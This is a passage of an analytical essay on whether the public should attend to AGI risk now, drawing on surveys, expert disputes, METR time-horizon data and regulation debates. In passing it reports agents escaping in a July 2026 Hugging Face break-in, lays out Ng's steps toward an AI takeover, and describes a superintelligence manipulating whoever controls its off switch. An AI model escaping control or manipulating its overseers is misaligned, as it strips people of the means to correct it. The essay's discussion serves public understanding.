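The pharmacy is invented, but work of this length is within reach of current systems. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. An agent could do worse with messy pharmacy records. Ruth could not have learned any of this from her ten-second exchange, even if the chatbot and the agent ran on the same model, because much of the difference comes from the time, tools and access that people give the system.

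Other systems are not available to the public, and even for experts, personal experience is a poor guide to what a system can do at its best. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. A mathematician who had tried it on a single problem would probably have seen it fail, and might have been unimpressed by a system that could produce hundreds of new results.

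Most people also don't use the best AI on sale. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Some of the others have accounts through an employer, but most presumably use the free version, which carries advertising, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The models on offer vary widely. Luna originally cost a fifth as much as Sol, the most capable model in the same family, and about a twenty-fifth as much after the July price cut.

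A more expensive model is not proportionally more capable, and abilities that are expensive one year often become cheap the next. To that extent, iterative deployment works as OpenAI intends, and the public catches up after a delay. The delay could become much longer for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may restrict the model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but the public would then have no direct experience of the systems that most need watching. People who know AI only through consumer products might even think progress had stalled.

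### Does using AI make people more or less worried?

In June 2026 ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, while attitudes to AI were getting worse (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). This might suggest that the more people use AI, the less they like it. Olson comes close to concluding this in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried* (2026), citing a Pew survey in which adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect harm from AI.

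But Olson compared age groups rather than individuals. Young people as a group could use AI heavily and worry about it a lot even if the worried ones were mostly those who avoided it. Dividing the same survey by income or ethnicity also gives the opposite result, as these figures from Gottfried and colleagues show.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively |
|---|---|---|
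| Under 30 | 66% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 24% |
| White | 46% | 43% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, yet they are 15 points apart on whether AI will be bad for society. Part of the gap between the oldest and youngest adults comes from older people being less certain, as 21% of those aged 65 and over were not sure what AI would do to society, compared with 8% of those under 30. If we leave out unsure respondents, that age gap shrinks from 13 points to about 8.

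Use doesn't easily explain changes in attitudes over time either. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Attitudes improved and then worsened while use of ChatGPT kept growing, more than doubling between 2023 and 2026, so something other than the amount of use must have changed.

Young adults became more negative about AI much faster than everyone else. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear about work is a plausible reason, since many people that age are looking for their first proper job, but Gallup did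 not test this.

In Gallup's surveys, young adults became more familiar with AI and more worried about jobs at the same time. Younger people were still somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to cost jobs, both in Gallup's surveys, where 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected job losses, and in a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026). CBS suggested that this might be because younger people are more familiar with the technology. Familiarity might have a calming effect that bad news outweighed, but neither poll gives much reason to think so.

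Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, the study that comes closest to comparing individual users with non-users. Most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's abilities and impact, whereas users were overwhelmingly positive about both. Using AI may improve people's opinions of it, or people who already like it may be more likely to use it. Some non-users had moral objections, and one wrote that the technology was built on "the theft of intellectual properties". Only 6.5% of the sample, about 62 people, were non-users, and the recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people already interested in it.

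OpenAI says that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of task, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad in *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. OpenAI attributes this to growing confidence. But if the figures cover only people who still use the product after six months, they leave out everyone who tried it and gave up.

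A trial that randomly gave half of a group of non-users a good chatbot and compared them with the other half would be much better evidence. Until someone runs one, it is safer to say that people distinguish AI's effects on them from its effects on society. In Pew's survey, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it, while 40% expected AI to be bad for society. The same person can consistently believe that chatbots help their productivity and that AI will be bad for society.

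### The failures that users notice

Li and colleagues also studied which problems come to people's minds. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, covering 12 kinds of failure, and showed each participant one. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Half of the versions described only the situation, and the researchers asked what could go wrong. The other half also described the failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and the researchers asked how likely it was and what might follow.

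When asked what could go wrong, people mostly named faults they could see in an answer. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of responses, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact, came up in 26.7%. People rarely mentioned how companies collect training data or companies' failure to explain what a model cannot do. Someone may therefore become very good at catching a chatbot's mistakes while learning almost nothing about the decisions behind the chatbot.

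People also rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is a leading worry in other surveys. This may be because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm. The scenarios also did not cover systems that escape human control, so the study does not show whether people would think of that danger. It does suggest that using a chatbot is unlikely to bring it to mind.

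When asked in general terms about AI's impact, people mostly talked about effects on society, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. Concrete scenarios helped them also think of injuries, financial losses and false information. Meta partly funded the research, though the results aren't especially flattering to AI companies.

### Companions and personal agents

In Pew's survey, 10% of adults, and 20% of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A smaller share of adults used them for companionship. Character.AI, a service built around conversations with invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. Cases like these make it easier to believe that an AI system could influence people against their own interests, even without superhuman intelligence. They may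 also strengthen Ruth's mistaken picture of a dangerous AI as one that hates its users, since someone who has spent months with a chatbot that professes affection can easily imagine one that professes hatred.

Personal agents could give people a more useful picture of the risk, because they act on a person's behalf. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, CNA reported.

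If Ruth asks such an agent to cut her household bills, it might cancel the phone line her elderly mother relies on, because the line was expensive and nobody had used it for weeks. The agent would have done what she asked but not what she wanted, which is a small, harmless version of misalignment. She could learn more about the problem from this than from years of spotting factual errors in a chatbot's answers. She might equally well restore the line and conclude that an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. Pew and CBS News surveyed people before Dots and Muse were available, so their results don't show which lesson people are drawing.

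## What are the arguments that the public need not attend to AGI yet?

If Ruth restores her mother's phone line and decides that an agent's mistakes are easy to undo, she may also decide that she needn't think about AGI yet. Many people who know far more about AI would agree with her, but for different reasons. Some think AGI is too far off, and some would leave it to experts. Others say that people like Ruth can't influence it, that attention to AGI distracts from the harm AI already does, or that early alarm will backfire.

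### AGI is too far away to think about

In February 2015 an interviewer asked Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, about machines wiping out humanity. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He imagined people dying of pollution in a Martian colony hundreds of years from now, and said "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). A year later he gave a conference audience a shorter version without the explanation (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

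This argument works only if AGI is very far off and people can do nothing useful about it until it is closer. Ng cited machine translation as evidence that it is far off. Programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

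That evidence is now out of date, because the best public models can finish some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. It is still reasonable to think AGI is decades away, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, but "hundreds of years" is much harder to defend. The claim that nobody can do useful work yet has weakened even more, because researchers can now study a real case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

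In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replies that nobody can rule out reaching AGI by adding some trick to current methods, and that laws and treaties take years to set up. He adds that most AI researchers, including him, used to think abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. When people object that chatbots only predict the next word or lack true intelligence, he answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, not how it does it.

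Ng's case has also changed. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he relied on improbability instead of distance. He divided an AI takeover within the next 100 years into three steps:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
- Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100).
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

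Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he thought the risk was vanishingly small.

Listing the steps helps critics see exactly which one they dispute. But the answer is extremely sensitive to the guesses. If each step had a 10% chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The steps also affect one another, since a system clever enough to get past the other AI systems would probably be better than most at getting weapons. Ng supported his low figure for the first step partly by saying that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law. The July 2026 break-in makes that reassurance less convincing, though it doesn't show that an AI system would choose to wipe out humanity.

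Ng and Bengio also disagree about the burden of proof. Ng says he can no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead hostile aliens here. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. Some critics compare his position to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability decisive. Bengio answers that 5% is not tiny, though he accepts that such figures are subjective and not enough to settle policy. Ng thinks researchers overestimate the risk of disasters that are easy to picture. He has a point, but his comparison with aliens is not quite fair, because several large companies are spending heavily to build advanced AI and there is no similar effort to attract aliens.

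In September 2026 Andrew Ng called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). People can accept everything AI can now do and still hold that view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that limiting what a system can do is enough to keep it safe, even if its goals are wrong.

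About half of American adults never use a chatbot, which fits the idea that AI is spreading slowly. But a system could be dangerous before it spreads widely, since a model that only its developer uses could still escape or help build its successor. The July incident supports both sides of the argument about control, because the agents got out but did no lasting damage.

Other doubters expect people to step in before things go badly wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints" argument. They cite Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would hold once a superintelligence exists, since it could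 manipulate whoever controls the switch. They take the earlier checkpoints more seriously. But "don't build one" is a weak reason for the public to ignore AGI, because someone has to make that decision and several companies are trying to build a superintelligence.

### Experts should deal with it

Ruth's customers don't test the tablets she hands them, and they would be no safer if they tried. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay by someone who works on AGI safety, expresses the hope that the public could likewise leave AGI to "the relative experts", though its author had begun to doubt that it would. Trusting experts is sensible when they broadly agree, when they don't depend on the industry they judge, and when a regulator can act on what they find, as is mostly the case with aircraft safety.

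AI experts don't broadly agree on how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of it happening within a decade above 10%. Ball reports in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable". Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times Ng's, although Ng's covers ten times as many years. As Swoboda and colleagues say of a similar gap between Hinton and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

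Experts also change their minds. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). So experts do not agree among themselves that they have the risk under control. Their disagreement is still no reason for the public to settle the technical questions, just as patients should not vote on a diagnosis when their doctors disagree.

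Few of them are independent, either. Hubinger works for a company that builds frontier models, and Huang sells the chips they run on. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September set off that month's alarm, at least gave up his shares in the company. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies, charities and individual commentators can all gain from fear of AI, a charge discussed in a later section. Ball's complaint about the industry's warnings, that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, applies equally to the industry's reassurances.

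AI regulation is only partly in place. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the largest models to address risks including loss of control, and Constantin reports that these obligations already apply. The United States, where the leading companies are based, has no AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026), asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. These experts are asking for outside help, which weakens the case for leaving the matter to them.

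Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is limited because airlines have millions of flights to count, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. But it shows a part of the decision that no expert can make for other people. Bengio would accept a slower cure for cancer in return for time to make AI safe, but someone with cancer might not, and more technical knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

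Medicine also shows that the public sometimes has to pay attention before it can safely stop. Congress didn't require drug makers to prove that new medicines worked until 1962, amid public anger over thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Ruth's customers can ignore drug testing today partly because an earlier generation paid attention to it.

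### Ordinary people can't change the outcome

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, argues that he can't change what OpenAI builds and would lose sleep worrying about it, so he is better off not worrying. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) makes the more limited argument that Coxon's warning was valuable but too vague to act on. It named no project to shut down and no law to pass, so she thinks it was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and expected the fear to lead to "terrible policy".

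The argument seems right about private worry. If Ruth spent ten minutes a day dreading extinction, she would lose about 61 hours a year without making anyone safer. But how much she worries has little to do with how much she could usefully contribute. She could spend one evening reading about the subject, write to her representative in Congress, take AI into account when she votes, and otherwise forget about it. Anxiety might push her to do those things, but she could also do them without it.

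Ruth's letter alone would almost certainly change nothing. The same is true of one vote or one union membership, yet people win elections and strikes by acting together. A legislator can ignore three letters about AI more easily than three thousand. Ruth's inability to change the outcome alone is a good reason not to make AGI her life's work, but it doesn't justify millions of people doing nothing. Forlini's complaint about vagueness is also somewhat weaker now that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which voters can ask their representatives to support, oppose or improve.

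A harder version of the argument is that even governments can't stop AGI, because the knowledge is already out and a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. Bengio accepts that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles, but he answers that lowering the chance of catastrophe would be worthwhile even if nobody could remove it, and that rival governments share an interest in not losing control. A treaty would also work only if each side could check that the other was complying, which is difficult because software is easy to alter and hide. Bengio hopes that governments could track the advanced chips that AGI training needs, since few companies make them, but he admits that this could fail if training became vastly cheaper. Verification is a serious obstacle that public attention alone won't remove.

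### Talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The usual answer is that attention is limited. Ng told the Senate forum that Congress and the White House can give AI only limited attention, so fear of catastrophe may distract them from products that are already dangerous. The UK House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

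The argument holds only if talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to fraud, biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individual readers, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

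Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in content. In the first study, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Participants in the third gave all three ratings.

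If the headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted the p-values to account for chance findings. By convention, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
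|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
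| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results on immediate harm is negative. It came very close to significance, so the experiments did find some sign of distraction. But the third study tested the same thing on more people and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its measurements should also be less noisy, because each person rated every statement, whereas people in the second study rated only one of each kind. If anything, the first study suggests that reading about extinction also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

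In the third study, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm was less likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who took extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far above that of biased hiring software, so some participants may not have been picturing everyone dying.

These experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people caring about deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures. A participant can rate every danger on a list highly, but an editor who leads with extinction has to move another story down the page, and a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding,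 expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines in 2024 are also much less exposure than several weeks of news about Coxon.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that concern about extinction distracts politicians from AI's present harms, and found few. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, while President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and their examples stop in 2024. The EU's AI Act supports their conclusion, because a single paragraph about it covers both disinformation and loss of control.

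The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, joked that the extinction warnings of September 2026 were good news for AI companies because they made arguments about data centres look trivial. But the public still seems to care about data centres, since opposition to having one nearby was higher in Quinnipiac's late September poll than in March. Nobody has yet measured how the warnings affected legislators' use of their time.

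### Early alarm will backfire

Huang has called it "irresponsible" for AI leaders to scare the public with doomsday stories. People who take the danger much more seriously than he does also worry that alarm could backfire by making AI a partisan issue, damaging the credibility of those who warn about it, or pushing governments and companies to race harder.

Climate change is the usual precedent for the first of these. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites a 2013 study by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber on how American opinion split along party lines. As the evidence and expert opinion converged, roughly half the public became more sceptical that humans were causing warming. The essay suggests that people tend to believe what their friends and allies believe, so more evidence may only give them more material for arguments.

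The precedent doesn't show that climate scientists should have waited. The essay says the reasons for the split are unclear, and nothing in it suggests that speaking ten years later would have prevented it. Climate policy also threatened from the start to raise fuel prices and harm the livelihoods of whole regions, whereas most voters wouldn't notice a delay in the next frontier model. When the essay appeared, opinions on AI did not follow party lines.

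Views of AI have begun to divide by party, as AP-NORC's September poll showed, although most Republicans in that poll also thought AI was developing too fast. Party leaders and the media have sent mixed signals too. President Trump has tried to calm the fears, according to Siegler. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire treated Coxon's warning as hysteria but noted that Fox had interviewed him. If Sanders remains the best-known sponsor of a ban, Republicans may come to see the whole subject as a left-wing cause.

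Lost credibility may be the bigger danger. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls the ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle expects people tired of such predictions to dismiss the AI warnings by instinct, though he thinks the AI warnings deserve more respect. In November 2026, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) pointed out that 2027, the year the *AI 2027* forecast had given as most likely, was about six weeks away. A quiet 2027 would not refute the forecast, because its median estimates were later and AI doesn't kill everyone in its scenario until 2030, but many people would probably think the forecast had failed.

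Even a careful forecast has the same problem. If Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10%, humanity would still be very likely to survive the decade, and if it did, his critics would say he had been wrong. Successful prevention would also look like a false alarm. Many people remember the millennium bug as a hoax, although programmers had spent years fixing it.

So far, the public has not stopped listening. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described in March how the alarm of 2023 had faded as people got used to AI at work and school. Six months later, Coxon's post drew 150 million views, even though Fortune counts it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. The views don't show that readers believed him, however, and Constantin reports that tech workers had turned the post's format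 into a joke within days.

The *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI by making it sound all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues answer that there is no evidence of this, and that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment. They may be too quick to dismiss the argument. People who feared what others would do with AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, so alarm has added at least two competitors to the race. But those people were wealthy or highly skilled technologists who could start a company. Ordinary readers can't respond to the news by building a rival model, and most of the public wants AI to slow down.

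### What has changed since 2023

The argument that AGI is too far off to matter yet has weakened most. In 2023 it was still reasonable to treat AGI as a problem for another generation, but doing so now means taking one side of an open dispute. Doubts about whether AGI would be dangerous have weakened less, because an AI system's skill at writing software is not evidence that it would want to harm anyone.

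Leaving the matter to experts has also become harder to defend, as many of them now ask for outside help. People have more reason to rely on a regulator in Europe, where a law is in force, than in the United States. The claim that ordinary people can't do anything is weaker now that they have proposals to support or oppose, but the case against being anxious about AGI is as good as ever.

Hoes and Gilardi's results substantially weaken the distraction argument as a claim about individual people, but it remains largely untested as a claim about newspapers and legislatures. The last months of 2026 would be a good time to test it there. The fear that warnings will backfire has grown stronger, because the parties are further apart and some of the best-known warnings now include dates. That is a good reason to be careful about how warnings are given, particularly about attaching years to them,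 but it would be a reason for silence only if nothing useful could be done before the danger was obvious to everyone.

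## What are the arguments for public attention early?

People who want the public to attend to AGI now have to show that there is something useful to do before the danger is obvious. They mainly argue that lawmaking is slow, that people deserve a say in the risks they run, that companies and governments need public pressure to restrain them, and that a prepared public may respond better to an accident. Many AI safety groups, which used to work mostly in private, now accept at least some of these arguments and address the public directly.

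### Laws take years and AI changes in months

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 34 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the United States Studies Centre, the law made California the first American state to impose specific transparency obligations on AI companies. Large developers must publish their safety practices and report severe incidents to the authorities. The law is light, since developers still don't need permission to release a model.

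If a light law takes nearly three years, a strict one may take longer, and AI could become dangerous in that time. To have good laws in time, legislators therefore have to start before the danger is obvious, and they rarely start on a subject that voters ignore.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR in November that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about nine times in 34 months, increasing by a factor of about 512. A system that could just manage a ten-minute task at the start would manage an 85-hour task at the end, or about two weeks of full-time work.

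This illustration applies a recent rate to an earlier period when progress was slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives two longer-run rates, which produce smaller numbers.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Doublings in 34 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 5.3 | about 40 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 7.9 | about 240 times |
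| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | 9.4 | about 700 times |

METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. That is about six doublings in 29 months.

The starting date matters too. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. If we count from the veto, even the fastest rate gives only a little over three doublings, or a tenfold increase.

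The calculation also assumes that longer tasks are a fair measure of how much AI has changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell within that easier range. METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, partly because AI agents do worse on messy tasks.

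Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam says the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem for the calculation. Even if the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, it would grow sevenfold in 34 months, which is still a lot of change for one law to cover.

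The trend on METR's own tasks looks fairly solid. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The inference from those tasks to the abilities that would make AI dangerous is weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

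Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for early attention because AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may take to act. Amodei also raises a strong objection to legislating early. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has had this trouble with its own voluntary rules. He thinks items that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the effort spent on a fixed list of requirements, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

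Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53 first, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter rules later. Shakeel Hashim criticized this sequence in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. The transparency law alone had taken almost three, so Hashim asked why anyone should expect binding rules in less than one.

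In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says it is time for binding rules, modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

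The danger of premature rules is a good reason to delay detailed requirements, but a much weaker reason to ignore the subject, because some preparation doesn't depend on knowing what form the harm will take. A government can hire people who know how to test models, or require companies to report incidents. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

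Legislators can also move quickly when they are frightened. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But much of that money went out through existing tax offices and banks, and no legislature can create an experienced team of AI testers in two weeks.

### Having a say in the risk

Some people argue that it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, and that frontier developers may be doing this to everyone. They think the public should be consulted about AGI first, just as a pharmacist would expect a public hearing before a company stored explosives next door. Nobody can agree to a risk they have never heard of, so the public needs to know about it while there is still time to refuse.

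Taken literally, a requirement that everyone agree can't be met. Someone among eight billion people will always say no, and young children and future generations can't answer. The same requirement would have prevented cars and power stations.

Elected governments accept some risks on people's behalf, and voters can remove those governments. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public. Spread evenly over 75 years, the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly seven times that limit. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is a matter of opinion and covers more than extinction. But most AI developers, unlike the owner of a chemical plant, would not have to satisfy a regulator before running a risk anywhere near that size.

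Even this weaker kind of consent is incomplete. American voters help choose the people who could regulate OpenAI, but Kenyans face the same risk of extinction and have no vote in those elections. An international agreement would partly address this, though individual Kenyans would still have little influence over it.

The public also lacks information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public unable to check METR's conclusions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape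 human control. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation she doesn't understand because surgeons have records of how earlier patients fared, but nobody has such records for AGI.

The argument therefore gives little support to holding a referendum on AGI, and much more to publishing the evidence and giving some accountable body the power to say no.

### A brake on companies and governments

AI companies want revenue and fear their rivals, while governments want economic growth and a military lead, so both have reasons to hurry. The industry also spends money on politics. According to Transformer, Google and Meta launched a political fund with $10 million to back candidates for California's legislature, and Meta spent $6.4 million in two months on advertisements presenting data centres as a source of jobs. Most of the people who would bear the risk can't match that spending, but they can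 vote, and in polls a large majority of Americans favour regulation.

Voters have helped to slow a race between rival powers before. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. Parents grew alarmed about the fallout, especially after researchers in St Louis found rising levels of radioactive strontium-90 in baby teeth. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere. Public pressure was only one cause, since the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the leaders. The treaty didn't end the arms race, because testing continued underground, where it no longer contaminated children's milk.

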